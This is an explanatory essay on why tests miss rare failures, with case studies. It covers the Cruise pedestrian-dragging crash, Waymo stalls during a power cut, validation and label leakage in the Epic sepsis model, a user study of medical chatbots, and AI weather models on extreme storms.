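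Cruise's driving records would have been little help in finding the flaw. The company said its cars had driven more than five million miles before one was involved in a pedestrian injury. By the rule of three, five million miles without such an injury gives an upper bound of about one per 1.7 million miles, assuming the miles were comparable. More importantly, the records almost certainly contained no example of a person trapped under a car. The flaw could have been in every car all that time without causing harm, because nothing had triggered it.

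The exact sequence of events in the crash was unusual, but several parts of it were not. Koopman gives the example of a pedestrian who is stuck in the next lane, sees a car coming and runs back to the kerb. Any experienced city driver could imagine that, and it would have tested whether the Cruise car treated someone who had just got stuck there as a hazard. Exponent said the car's failure to predict that the pedestrian it hit might re-enter its lane contributed to the crash.

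The result of a simulated test also depends on what counts as a pass. While the woman was crossing its lane, the car sped up from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph because its software predicted, correctly, that she would leave the lane before the car arrived. If she had then reached the far kerb, a simulated test that only counted collisions would have passed the car. Koopman argues that the car may have broken a California rule requiring drivers to slow down or otherwise protect pedestrians in a crosswalk, and a test based on that rule would have flagged the acceleration.

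Engineers could also have tested the pull-over decision without inventing a hit-and-run. They could have placed a simulated body in front of a car, made the tracking data incomplete, and checked what the software did after the impact. Making such a test accurate is harder, because the simulator would need to reproduce what the sensors can and can't detect next to the bumper and how a wheel behaves when it pushes against a person. If the simulated sensors tracked the body perfectly, as the depth sensor in the small-car experiment tracked its obstacles, the car would stay where it was and pass the test.

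Exponent found no broken hardware and no code that behaved differently from what was intended. Pulling over after a minor bump is usually sensible, since a stationary car can cause another crash. But the design lacked a good rule for cases where the car had hit something it couldn't identify.

### After the crash

California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, accusing the company of failing to disclose that the car had moved again and dragged the woman. Quinn Emanuel found that Cruise had tried to show regulators the full video, but that connection problems probably disrupted the playback in three meetings and nobody pointed out the dragging. The firm found no evidence that Cruise intended to mislead regulators. Whatever the reason for the omission, other developers and regulators can only add a failure to their own tests if they hear about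 it.

In November, Cruise recalled the software in 950 cars. According to NHTSA, the federal road-safety regulator, the company said that a car with the update "would have remained stationary" in the October crash. That claim is plausible, but it covers only what happened after the impact, in a scenario that was by then known. It doesn't mean that the updated car would have braked earlier or kept track of the woman. Staying still also has drawbacks, and Cruise had already clashed with the city over cars that blocked traffic and got in the way of emergency crews.

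Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) reports that the chief executive resigned, nine other executives lost their jobs and the company laid off 24% of its staff. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business in December 2024.

### Waymo in the dark

Two years after the Cruise crash, Waymo's cars in the same city failed in nearly the opposite way, by staying still when they should have moved.

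Waymo runs driverless taxis in several American cities. On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation contributed to a power cut that affected about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco. Traffic lights went out across much of the city. Some Waymo cars stopped at junctions and held up traffic, and the company suspended its service.

Waymo explained a few days later that its cars already treated a dead signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but that a car sometimes requests confirmation from a remote worker that it is safe to go. Waymo said its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many of them sent requests at around the same time that the requests piled up.

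This can happen suddenly. Suppose 20 remote workers each need 30 seconds to answer a request, so they can answer 40 a minute. If ten requests arrive every minute, cars hardly wait, but if 60 arrive, the queue grows by 20 a minute. After ten minutes, 200 cars are waiting, and the next car to request help will wait about five minutes. By then, some of the waiting cars may be blocking others, which creates more situations that need a person.

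Waymo had clearly prepared for a broken traffic light, but it didn't say in its explanation whether it had simulated a power cut across a whole city. Testing one car at one dark junction would not have revealed the problem. The scenario had to include the rest of the fleet and the people answering its requests. A fairly crude simulation of the queue of requests would have been more useful than a perfectly realistic one of an unlit street. Tests of the Navy's drone boats likewise had to include other boats, because they could endanger one another when they idled in a crowded exercise.

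Waymo said it had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when it operated on a smaller scale. It promised to give its cars information about power cuts so that they could cross junctions more decisively where the traffic lights are out, and to improve its emergency plans. These changes should help in the next power cut, but a flood, an earthquake or a mobile network failure could produce a different kind of sudden demand, or cut the cars off from remote staff.

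### A good average

Even so, the available evidence suggests that Waymo's cars are much safer than human drivers. Kusano and colleagues (2025), most of them Waymo employees, compared the company's crashes over 56.7 million driverless miles, up to January 2025, with human crash rates in the same cities. They found 85% fewer crashes involving a suspected serious injury or death, 92% fewer that injured pedestrians, and 82% fewer that injured cyclists. Waymo has since reported similar results for 127 million miles, up to September 2025.

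The researchers' employer benefits from these figures, but American companies have to report serious robotaxi crashes to NHTSA, so outsiders can check many of them. The comparison with human drivers is harder to check, because people don't report every crash and don't drive exactly the same routes at the same times. Those problems would have to be very large to explain the whole difference. The evidence on deaths is much weaker, because the study's 56.7 million miles are only about a fifth of the 275 million miles without a death that Kalra and Paddock calculated would be needed to show, with 95% confidence, that self-driving cars match the human death rate.

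A fleet can also have a low crash rate even when some of its crashes come from failures that nobody expected. Suppose human drivers would have 100 injury crashes over a certain distance and a robotaxi fleet has 20. If an unknown fault then caused five more, the fleet would have 25, which is still 75% fewer than human drivers. A regulator looking only at the average would correctly conclude that the fleet was safe. But if engineers had known about the fault, they could perhaps have prevented all five crashes with one software update.

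Some failures don't appear in crash statistics. A car that sits at a dark junction for ten minutes could delay an ambulance, but it hasn't hit anyone and adds no miles while it waits. A count of crashes per million miles would miss that harm even if the fleet had driven a billion miles.

Robotaxis can also fail together, which human drivers usually don't. If one driver in San Francisco doesn't know what to do at a dead traffic light, most of the others will still manage. Cars that share the same software and remote staff may all get stuck in the same hour. Two fleets could have the same average failure rate over a year even if one has a few failures every day and the other has hundreds in a single evening.

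The average is still the right figure for deciding whether Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers in the cities studied, provided conditions stay about the same, but it is less useful for deciding whether to send the cars somewhere new. The miles in the 2025 study came from Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin, where it rarely or never snows, so they are weak evidence of how the cars would perform on icy roads.

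## A sepsis alarm and medical chatbots

A hospital that buys a prediction model a company has built from other hospitals' records is in much the same position as a snowy city about to get its first robotaxis. The usual check is external validation, which here means testing the model on the hospital's own patients. A large independent check of one of the most widely used models in American hospitals came out three years after the model's release. Medical chatbots are even harder to check, because the quality of their advice also depends on what the user types.

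### A model from three health systems

Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection in which the body damages its own organs. Prompt antibiotics and fluids improve patients' chances of survival, so hospitals want software that warns them early. Epic Systems, which sells electronic health record software, released one such program, the Epic Sepsis Model, in 2018. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) reports that Epic built the model from about 405,000 patient visits to three health systems between 2013 and 2015.

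The model is a penalised logistic regression. It multiplies each item in a patient's record, such as a temperature, laboratory result or drug, by a fixed weight, adds the products, and converts the sum into a score from 0 to 100. "Penalised" means that fitting keeps the weights small unless the data strongly support larger ones. The software recalculates the score several times an hour and alerts staff when the score reaches a threshold chosen by the hospital.

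Wong and colleagues tested the model at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's medical centre, which had supplied none of Epic's data. For 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019, they compared the model's scores with what happened to the patients. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays.

The area under the curve, or AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who doesn't. A perfect model has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. Sensitivity is the share of sepsis cases for which the model raises an alert. Alert burden is the number of alerts that staff must handle, most of which may be false.

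At Michigan the AUC was 0.63, which Wong and colleagues called substantially worse than the performance Epic had reported. With the alert set at a score of 6, the model raised an alert in 6,971 hospital stays (18%) and still missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases, a sensitivity of 33%. Only about one in eight stays with an alert involved sepsis. Most of the patients whose sepsis the model caught got timely antibiotics anyway. The other 183 did not, which is one for every 38 stays with an alert.

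Epic disputed the study, as Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Part of the disagreement was about what counts as sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, who co-wrote the study, said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but defined sepsis by billing codes alone, which he considered imprecise. A billing code can show that a patient had sepsis during a stay without showing the hour it began, which matters a great deal for an early warning.

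### Learning from doctors' suspicions

Hospital records include what doctors did as well as how patients were. Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis, orders a blood culture and starts antibiotics. The first version of Epic's model used antibiotics as an input, so the patient's score rises once the order is in the record. An hour later the patient meets the formal criteria for sepsis. A tester who later reviews the record finds a high score before the onset of sepsis and counts it as a successful prediction, even though the doctor had suspected sepsis before the score rose.

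This is called label leakage. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) measured its effect in 77,582 hospital stays at Michigan between 2018 and 2020. In 85% of the stays with sepsis, clinicians had ordered antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test (a blood test used when doctors suspect sepsis) before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. The researchers calculated the model's performance three times, with an earlier cut-off each time.

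| Scores counted | AUC | Sensitivity | Alerts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole stay | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before clinicians ordered any of the four | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Every row covers the same model and the same hospital. The 0.87 includes scores from after the patient already had sepsis, so it is almost no use for judging early warning. When only useful predictions are counted, the model does no better than guessing.

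Leakage explains only part of the fall in AUC from 0.62 to 0.47, because an earlier cut-off also leaves the model with less information. The typical record of a patient with sepsis contained 79 orders when the patient met the criteria but only 22 when treatment began. To separate the two effects, Kamran and colleagues built a simple model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, but no doctors' orders. Its AUC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. If having less data lowered the AUC of Epic's model by about the same amount, then roughly 0.06 of its 0.15 drop came from relying on what clinicians had done.

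The scoring method may also help explain why the AUC was slightly below 0.5. Each patient's score was their highest before the cut-off. Patients who never needed treatment had their whole stay to reach a high score, while for patients with sepsis, only scores before the first order counted.

External validation doesn't automatically expose leakage. Doctors at other hospitals also order antibiotics when they suspect sepsis, so a leaky model can do well there for the same reason. Testers have to decide which predictions would have given a doctor new information, and discard the rest. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) reports that external validations of the first version produced AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83, partly because researchers made this choice differently and partly because hospitals differ.

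### When patients and practice change

A model can also fail because the hospital no longer resembles the data the model was trained on. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021), in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, sort the causes of this distribution shift into changes in technology, in patients and settings, and in behaviour. One program for detecting hip fractures relied on which scanner and technician had produced the X-ray, so a new scanner could cause it to make errors. A hospital that takes over rural clinics gets different patients. When insurers paid differently for sepsis than for other causes of death, doctors recorded more sepsis, though patients were not necessarily sicker.

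Their main example is the Epic model at Michigan during the COVID-19 pandemic. The model's weights reflected the illnesses patients had from 2013 to 2015, when a fever in hospital was a reasonable sign of bacterial sepsis. COVID-19 also causes fever, and the weights stayed the same, so feverish COVID patients got higher scores whether or not they had bacterial sepsis. EHRIntelligence reports that nurses complained of too many alerts, and the hospital paused the alerts in April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID patient.

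Other hospitals had the same experience. With the alert threshold set at 6, daily alerts rose by 43% across 24 hospitals while the number of patients fell by 35%, according to the University of Michigan's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*. That is 2.2 times as many alerts per patient. Some of the extra alerts were justified, because hospitals had cancelled routine operations and the remaining patients were sicker on average. A good model would also have raised more alerts.

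Kamran and colleagues cite earlier research in which the model distinguished sepsis about as well in COVID patients as in others, despite the large difference in alerts. This can happen because the AUC, which measures how well the model distinguishes sepsis, depends only on how patients rank against one another. If every patient's score goes up by three points, the ranking and the AUC don't change, but many more patients cross the alert threshold. A hospital that monitored only the AUC might have missed the increase in alerts that its nurses noticed within weeks.

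Hospitals could not have found COVID-19 in their 2019 records, but engineers could still have stress-tested the sepsis alarm by raising patients' temperatures in old records and counting the alerts. To think of this test, they would only have needed to anticipate a bad flu season.

### Five trials of the same kind of drug

*Illusory generalizability of clinical prediction models* (Chekroud, Hawrilenko and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models built from carefully run clinical trials, which produce cleaner data than hospital records, work in new settings. It used five international trials of antipsychotic drugs for schizophrenia, all of which used the same symptom scale and measured patients after four weeks. The models used 217 facts known at the start, such as psychiatric history and blood tests, to predict which of the 1,513 patients with full data would have their symptoms go into remission.

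They report balanced accuracy, which is the average of the model's accuracy on patients in remission and its accuracy on patients not in remission. Random guessing would score about 0.5 on this measure.

| Patients used for the test | Average balanced accuracy | Tests clearly better than chance |
|---|---|---|
| The same patients used to build the model | 0.72 | 5 of 5 |
| Other patients in the same trial | 0.60 | 3 of 5 |
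| Patients in a different trial | 0.54 | 3 of 20 |
| Patients in one trial, after building on the other four | 0.54 | 2 of 5 |

The second row uses cross-validation, in which researchers build a model on nine-tenths of the patients, test it on the remaining tenth, and repeat this until every patient has been in the test group. Most published studies stop at this kind of internal test. Here, two-thirds of the fall from 0.72 to 0.54 showed up in cross-validation, before the model was tested on other trials. But the cross-validated score of 0.60 is only 0.10 better than guessing, and more than half of that advantage disappeared in the other trials.

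Chekroud and colleagues offer three possible reasons. Patients with the same diagnosis may differ too much between trials, as one trial enrolled teenagers and another enrolled older adults. The trials may not have recorded what matters most, such as a patient's social circumstances. Or the outcome may depend on features of the trial itself, such as how it recruited people. A model can't learn the effect of something that is the same for every patient in its data, however many patients there are.

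The last explanation fits the results only partly, because adding data from four different trials should have helped and didn't. The models also had little success between the trials that looked most alike. These results show that a decent cross-validation score is poor evidence that a medical model will work at a new hospital. They don't show that such models generally fail there, because they concern only one disease, and its outcomes are notoriously hard to predict.

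### The revised sepsis model

Epic let each hospital fit the model to its own patients instead of pooling data from more hospitals. The second version, released in 2022, uses decision trees in place of fixed weights. Developers train it on Sepsis-3, an international definition of sepsis, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026). Its inputs still include medication and procedures.

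Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the updated sepsis model on 227,091 patient visits to four health systems. They set the alert threshold at each system so that the model would catch 60% of sepsis cases.

| Health system | AUC | Score needed to catch 60% of cases | Alerted visits with sepsis | Alerts per case in the next 12 hours |
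|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 35 |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 26 |
| Emory, Georgia | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 22 |
| MetroHealth, Ohio | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 21 |

Epic's own tests at three sites had given AUCs between 0.83 and 0.86, so this time the developer's figures roughly matched the hospitals'. The old version scored between 0.65 and 0.84 on the same visits. The new version also seems to depend much less on doctors already suspecting sepsis. When the researchers counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture, the AUC fell by 0.01 to 0.03.

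The alert burden is still heavy, and the average leaves out some cases that the model had no chance to catch. The model's scores are unreliable in the first hour without a blood count, so the researchers excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria in that hour before a count was available. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. Counting them as missed lowers the sensitivity there from 60% to about 42%.

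Live use may also have made the new version look more accurate than it was. Under the Sepsis-3 rules that the study used, a patient counts as a case only if someone orders both a culture and antibiotics. An alert can prompt a doctor to order them, and a borderline patient can then count as a correct prediction. Only the new version could benefit from this, because its alerts were live during the study while the old version ran silently. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that live alerts could have inflated the accuracy, but point out that the recorded rate of sepsis did not change after the switch, which makes a large effect unlikely.

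Local training is a plausible reason for the improvement, but the study can't show how much it contributed. All four health systems trained the model on their own patients, so the study had no version without local training for comparison. They also received a new algorithm and a new definition of sepsis at the same time. Even after local training, the score needed to catch 60% of cases varied from 14 to 37. A hospital that copied another's threshold could miss far more cases than it expected, or get far more alerts.

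The share of alerts that are right also depends on how common sepsis is, just as the mix of missiles and friendly aircraft mattered for Patriot. In Oregon, the model caught 60% of sepsis cases and correctly raised no alert for 88% of other patients. Sepsis occurred in 6.4% of visits there, so about a quarter of alerts were right. At MetroHealth's rate of 1.8%, a model that matched those 60% and 88% figures would be right in only about 8% of alerts.

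Finlayson and colleagues suggest that a hospital first run a new model silently, calculating its scores without showing them to staff. The hospital can then measure the model's local accuracy and how often it would alert before anyone relies on it. Because the alerts are hidden, staff can't respond to them in ways that make them seem correct. A silent run can't show how staff will respond once they see the alerts, or how the model will perform if a new disease arrives later. It can also be hard to arrange. Wong and colleagues could not run both versions silently side by side because the four health systems already depended on sepsis alerts for patient care.

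In August 2025, more than 100 organisations were still using the original version, while 95 organisations with a total of 731 hospitals had the new one. Wong and colleagues didn't test whether the new version saves lives, which would require a different kind of study.

### Chatbots and the public

A sepsis model gets its information from hospital records, but a chatbot relies on what the person asking for advice tells it, and that person may leave out an important symptom. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in a randomised experiment. Their paper, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, was first released as a preprint in April 2025.

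The researchers recruited 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom and gave each one or two of ten written scenarios. In one scenario, a 20-year-old student suddenly gets a terrible headache at the cinema. Participants had to say which conditions might be responsible and what the patient should do, on a five-step scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Three doctors had agreed on the right course of action for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

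Three groups each used one chatbot: GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or their own knowledge. The researchers collected 600 answers from each group. They also gave the full scenarios directly to the chatbots, without a human user.

| Chatbot | Named a relevant condition, alone | Named one while talking to a participant | Chose the right action, alone |
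|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

In their final answers, participants with a chatbot named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time and chose the right action less than 44.2% of the time. The control group did just as well at choosing an action, and its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high.

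### Where the conversations went wrong

On average, the chatbots named a relevant condition in 95% of cases when given the whole scenario, but in only about 69% of their conversations with participants. Participants then included a relevant condition in their final answer in less than 34.5% of cases. The rate therefore fell by about 26 percentage points between the full-scenario test and the conversations, and by at least another 34 between the conversations and the final answers.

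To find out why, the researchers read 30 of the conversations. In 16 of them, the participant's first message left out important information, and in nine of those the missing information never came up. Patients often can't tell which symptoms matter, but doctors know which questions to ask. Some participants asked narrow questions, such as whether stress might be the cause, which led the chatbot to give a narrow answer.

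The chatbots also made mistakes. Two participants described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain, in very similar words. One was correctly told to seek emergency care, but the other was told to lie down in a dark room. In another conversation, the chatbot gave someone in Britain an incomplete American phone number and the Australian emergency number.

Participants also had trouble telling the chatbots' good suggestions from the bad ones. The chatbots mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only 34% of them were relevant. Participants listed an average of 1.33 conditions in their final answers, and 39% of those were relevant, which is only slightly better than if they had picked from the chatbots' suggestions at random.

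### What exams and simulated patients predicted

Developers often test medical chatbots on questions from licensing exams. Bean and colleagues took 236 such questions about the conditions in their scenarios and compared each chatbot's exam score with its users' results. The exam scores were almost always higher than the users' results and largely unrelated to them. In several cases, a chatbot scored above 80% on the exam questions while fewer than 20% of its users gave the right answer. An exam question includes everything needed to answer it, so it can't test whether a chatbot would ask about a missing symptom.

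Tests with simulated patients gave far too optimistic results, although they should be better than testing a chatbot alone because they include a conversation. The researchers told a language model to play the patient, gave it the same scenario and questions as the human participants, and let it consult each chatbot. They ran ten conversations for every combination of chatbot and scenario, or 300 in total. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time and chose the right action 57.3% of the time. For conditions, this was closer to the human results than the chatbots' solo scores were.

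Simulated patients were also a poor guide to which scenarios would cause people trouble. When simulated patients scored ten points higher on one scenario than on another, people scored only about three points higher at choosing an action with GPT-4o. For naming conditions, the two groups' scores were unrelated. These estimates are rough because there were only ten scenarios.

The simulated patients behaved too much alike, and more conversations of the same kind would not have fixed this. In 26 of the 30 combinations of scenario and chatbot, either all ten simulated patients chose the right action or none did. Real people given the same scenario and chatbot varied much more.

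### Newer chatbots and better simulations

The experiment took place in autumn 2024, and developers have since replaced the chatbots it tested with much more capable ones. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical exams, but say it is unclear whether their users will do better. A chatbot that asked good questions would address much of what went wrong, but more medical knowledge might not, because the chatbots in the study already named a relevant condition 95% of the time when they had the facts. Command R+ scored lowest at naming conditions on its own and highest in conversation, which suggests that the two abilities don't always go together. Its users still did no better than the others.

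Developers could also improve simulated patients by using real transcripts to build ones who forget symptoms, ask leading questions and ignore good advice, and by varying how often they do so. These patients would be less alike than the ones in this study. But someone would still have to check them against real people, ideally with a chatbot and scenarios that weren't used to build them. Otherwise the simulation might only reproduce how people talked to GPT-4o in 2024, and a different chatbot will prompt people to say different things.

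A silent trial is of limited use for chatbots. A hospital can calculate sepsis scores without showing them to anyone, because the patient's record exists either way, but testing a chatbot's conversations requires users who see its answers. Bean and colleagues therefore want developers to test chatbots with a varied group of real users before releasing them.

Their own experiment was still partly a simulation, because the participants weren't ill. They were paid £2.25 to read about someone else's symptoms. Someone in real pain might describe it more fully, or might panic and describe it worse. The scenarios covered common conditions, and results for rare ones could differ. Bean and colleagues chose written scenarios to avoid putting anyone at risk, and suggest moving to more realistic tests once chatbots do well on these.

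## Weather models and storms stronger than any in their training data

To test how a model handles storms stronger than any it has seen, weather researchers delete the strongest storms from the historical data, train the model on the rest, and then test it on real storms of the kind they deleted. This is the cleanest experiment among these cases because the researchers know exactly what is missing and can compare the model with others that trained on strong storms. Nobody could test the sepsis alarm on COVID-19 patients before there were any, and after the Cruise crash, outsiders couldn't tell what the company's tests had left out.

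### Learned and physics-based forecasts

A physics-based weather model divides the atmosphere into a grid of boxes. It uses equations for the movement of air, heat and moisture to calculate how the weather in each box will change over a short time, then repeats the calculation until it reaches the time being forecast.

A learned model has no such equations. Developers usually train it on ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) that combines observations with a physics-based model. The learned model receives the state of the atmosphere at one moment and predicts the state some hours later, often six. Training adjusts the model's weights to reduce the difference between its predictions and ERA5. To forecast five days ahead in six-hour steps, the trained model takes 20 steps, each starting from the result of the last.

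Machine-learning weather models run 10,000 to 100,000 times faster than leading physics-based ones and are often more accurate on average. But they learn from past weather, which includes few very strong storms.

### Deleting the strong storms

Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) retrained FourCastNet, an early learned weather model with public code, for their paper *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* A "gray swan" is a physically possible event so rare that the training data contain no example of it.

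The researchers made five versions of the ERA5 data for 1979–2015. They measured the strength of tropical cyclones (also called hurricanes or typhoons) by air pressure at sea level, which is lower in stronger storms. For one version, they deleted every moment when the pressure anywhere in the tropics was below 988 hectopascals (hPa). This removed about a quarter of the data, including roughly all storms in Categories 3 to 5, the top three on the hurricane scale. They then tested the models on 20 storms from 2018 to 2023 whose pressure fell below 970 hPa, which corresponds roughly to Category 5 in ERA5.

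| Training data | What the researchers removed | Forecasts of Category 5 storms |
|---|---|---|
| Full | Nothing | Fairly good, but somewhat too weak |
| Randomly thinned | A quarter of the data, but no strong storms | About as good as with full data |
| No strong storms | Moments with Category 3–5 storms anywhere in the tropics | Far too weak |
| No strong Pacific storms | The same, but only in the western Pacific | In that ocean, between "full" and "no strong storms" |
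| No strong Atlantic storms | The same, but only in the North Atlantic | In that ocean, between "full" and "no strong storms" |

The models trained without strong storms forecast the first day of a storm's growth with some success. But once the storm's real pressure approached 988 hPa, the limit of their training data, the forecast storms almost stopped strengthening, and their pressure barely fell below 980 hPa. When a forecast started after the storm had passed that limit, the models predicted that it would weaken.

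For Hurricane Lee in 2023, almost all the forecasts from models trained on the full or randomly thinned data showed the storm's pressure falling below 970 hPa, though about a day late. Every forecast from the models trained without strong storms kept it above 980 hPa. A forecaster using those models would have expected a Category 3 storm instead of a Category 5, with no sign that the forecast was wrong.

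The randomly thinned data rule out the explanation that the models had too little data. Random variation between training runs doesn't explain the result either, because Sun and colleagues trained five models on each version of the data from different random starting weights, and no forecast from the models trained without strong storms reached the real storms' lowest pressures. The main limitation is that they retrained only FourCastNet, which they chose partly because it takes relatively little computing power to train. Even so, each of the 25 models took about a week on four graphics processors. The researchers expect other learned models to have the same problem because those models learn in much the same way, but they didn't test this.

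### Why the average scores looked normal

The models trained without strong storms did about as well as the others on the usual tests of global weather, tropical weather and weaker cyclones. They even predicted the paths of the strongest storms about as well, because paths depend mostly on large-scale winds, which aren't rare.

Strong storms have little effect on average scores because they cover so little of the planet. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) reports that tropical cyclones of all strengths occupy only about 0.5% of the grid points in global climate simulations. If a model's typical error were the same everywhere and then doubled inside cyclones, the squared error there would quadruple, but the global mean squared error would rise by only 1.5%, and its square root, which researchers usually report, by about 0.7%.

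Training has the same weakness, because it also reduces an error averaged over the whole globe and many years. A tiny improvement in ordinary weather can reduce that average more than a large improvement in the strongest storms. Developers can give rare storms more weight in training, but this doesn't help if the data contain no such storms.

### Strong storms from another ocean

The data without strong tropical storms still contained very low pressures, because storms outside the tropics can have them too, but these examples didn't help. Storms outside the tropics draw their energy from temperature differences between air masses, while tropical cyclones draw it from heat released when moisture condenses, so the same low pressure comes with a different pattern of winds.

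Strong tropical storms from another ocean did help. Models trained without strong storms in the western Pacific still predicted that all the Category 5 storms there would strengthen, and many of their forecasts had pressures well below 970 hPa. For three of the 13 storms tested there, they did about as well as models trained on all the data. They did worse on the other ten, perhaps only because their training data had fewer strong storms, since about half of the strong storms removed from the data for the whole tropics came from the western Pacific.

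So a storm can be new to a place and still be covered by the training data. This seems to depend on whether the data contain a comparably strong storm from elsewhere, driven by the same processes. In *Predicting Beyond Training Data via Extrapolation versus Translocation*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) call this use of examples from elsewhere "translocation", and distinguish it from extrapolating beyond anything in the data.

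A storm hit the United Arab Emirates on 16 April 2024 and dropped 144 mm of rain on Dubai Airport, about a year and a half's worth, according to Magnusson, Hewson and Chevallier in *Unprecedented rainfall in the United Arab Emirates*. *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (2026) reports that the learned models GraphCast and AIFS forecast the rainfall up to eight days ahead, though it was roughly twice the regional maximum in the training data.

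AI weather models can also make poor predictions when a storm's strength is familiar but its behavior is rare. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) found that a learned model called Pangu-Weather predicted the paths of cyclones from 2020 to 2024 better overall than physics-based models did. But it did worse than those models on rare sudden turns, such as Typhoon Khanun's in 2023.

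### Record heat, cold and wind

Retraining a model for each kind of extreme takes a lot of computation, so most researchers test finished models on extremes that have happened. In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) looked for temperatures and wind speeds in 2018 and 2020 that broke the 1979–2017 record for their location and calendar month. In 2020 alone they found 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records, although a single heatwave can break records in many places.

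They compared GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and a third learned model, Fuxi, with HRES, ECMWF's high-resolution physics-based forecast. The learned models were mostly more accurate across all weather, but HRES had smaller errors on record-breaking events at almost every forecast length. The learned models' forecasts were too cool for heat records, too warm for cold records and too weak for wind records, and their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the record. The learned models also tended to make mistakes on the same events, so agreement between them would be weak evidence that a forecast was right.

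But testing only on record-breaking events that occurred favours a model that predicts too many, because it gets credit for the ones it catches and no penalty for false alarms. In *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, Biegert, Zhang (who also led the earlier study) and colleagues (2026) counted both missed records and false alarms in forecasts for 2022.

| Record | Model | Records missed | Predicted records that didn't happen | Records predicted per 100 observed |
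|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat | HRES | 47% | 65% | 152 |
| Heat | GraphCast | 70% | 50% | 60 |
| Heat | Aurora | 73% | 29% | 38 |
| Cold | HRES | 49% | 46% | 94 |
| Cold | GraphCast | 70% | 37% | 48 |
| Cold | Aurora | 65% | 22% | 45 |
| Wind | HRES | 62% | 62% | 99 |
| Wind | GraphCast | 91% | 68% | 27 |
| Wind | Aurora | 90% | 36% | 15 |

For every 1,000 heat records, HRES correctly predicted about 531 and gave 990 false alarms. Aurora, a newer learned model, correctly predicted about 268 but gave 112 false alarms. Which is better depends on how much worse it is to miss a heatwave than to prepare for one that doesn't arrive. HRES did better on a score that didn't count false alarms. The learned models generally did better at longer range on a score that could penalise false alarms three times as heavily as misses. Biegert and colleagues concluded that the forecasts contained roughly the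 same information about extremes, though Pangu-Weather's were the least informative.

The learned models underpredict extremes partly because they are trained to minimise squared error. Suppose there is a 90% chance of 35°C tomorrow and a 10% chance of 45°C. The single forecast with the smallest expected squared error is the average, 36°C. If the local record is 40°C, a model trained this way won't predict a new record, even if it has learned the odds perfectly. A forecast that is too mild therefore doesn't prove that a model can't extrapolate.

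### Newer models that forecast a range

The records study tested an "older generation" of learned models, according to Leonardo Olivetti, a researcher who wasn't involved in it (Tandon, 2026, *Traditional models still 'outperform AI' for extreme weather forecasts*). Newer models can produce an ensemble, a set of different forecasts for the same day. In the example above, about a tenth of the forecasts in a good ensemble would predict 45°C.

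*Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compared how two learned ensembles, WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen, and ECMWF's physics-based ensemble forecast heat in 2022. Depending on forecast length, 39% to 45% of heat records were hotter than every forecast in the physics-based ensemble. For the learned ensembles, the figure was 9% to 21%. The typical error of the ensemble average on these records was 2.8 to 4.1°C for the physics-based ensemble and 1.4 to 2.9°C for the learned ones.

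After a standard statistical correction, the physics-based ensemble did about as well as the learned ones on both measures, though the learned ensembles still had better overall scores for extremes. The results also depended on the reference data. ERA5 contained 622,799 heat records for 2022, and the ECMWF analysis that the researchers mainly used contained 795,818, but only 317,268 appeared in both. When the researchers used ERA5 instead, the physics-based ensemble sometimes did better. The learned models again did better when compared with measurements from 5,778 weather stations, but by a smaller margin. At those stations, 50–52% of records were hotter than every forecast in the learned ensembles, compared with 62–63% for the physics-based one.

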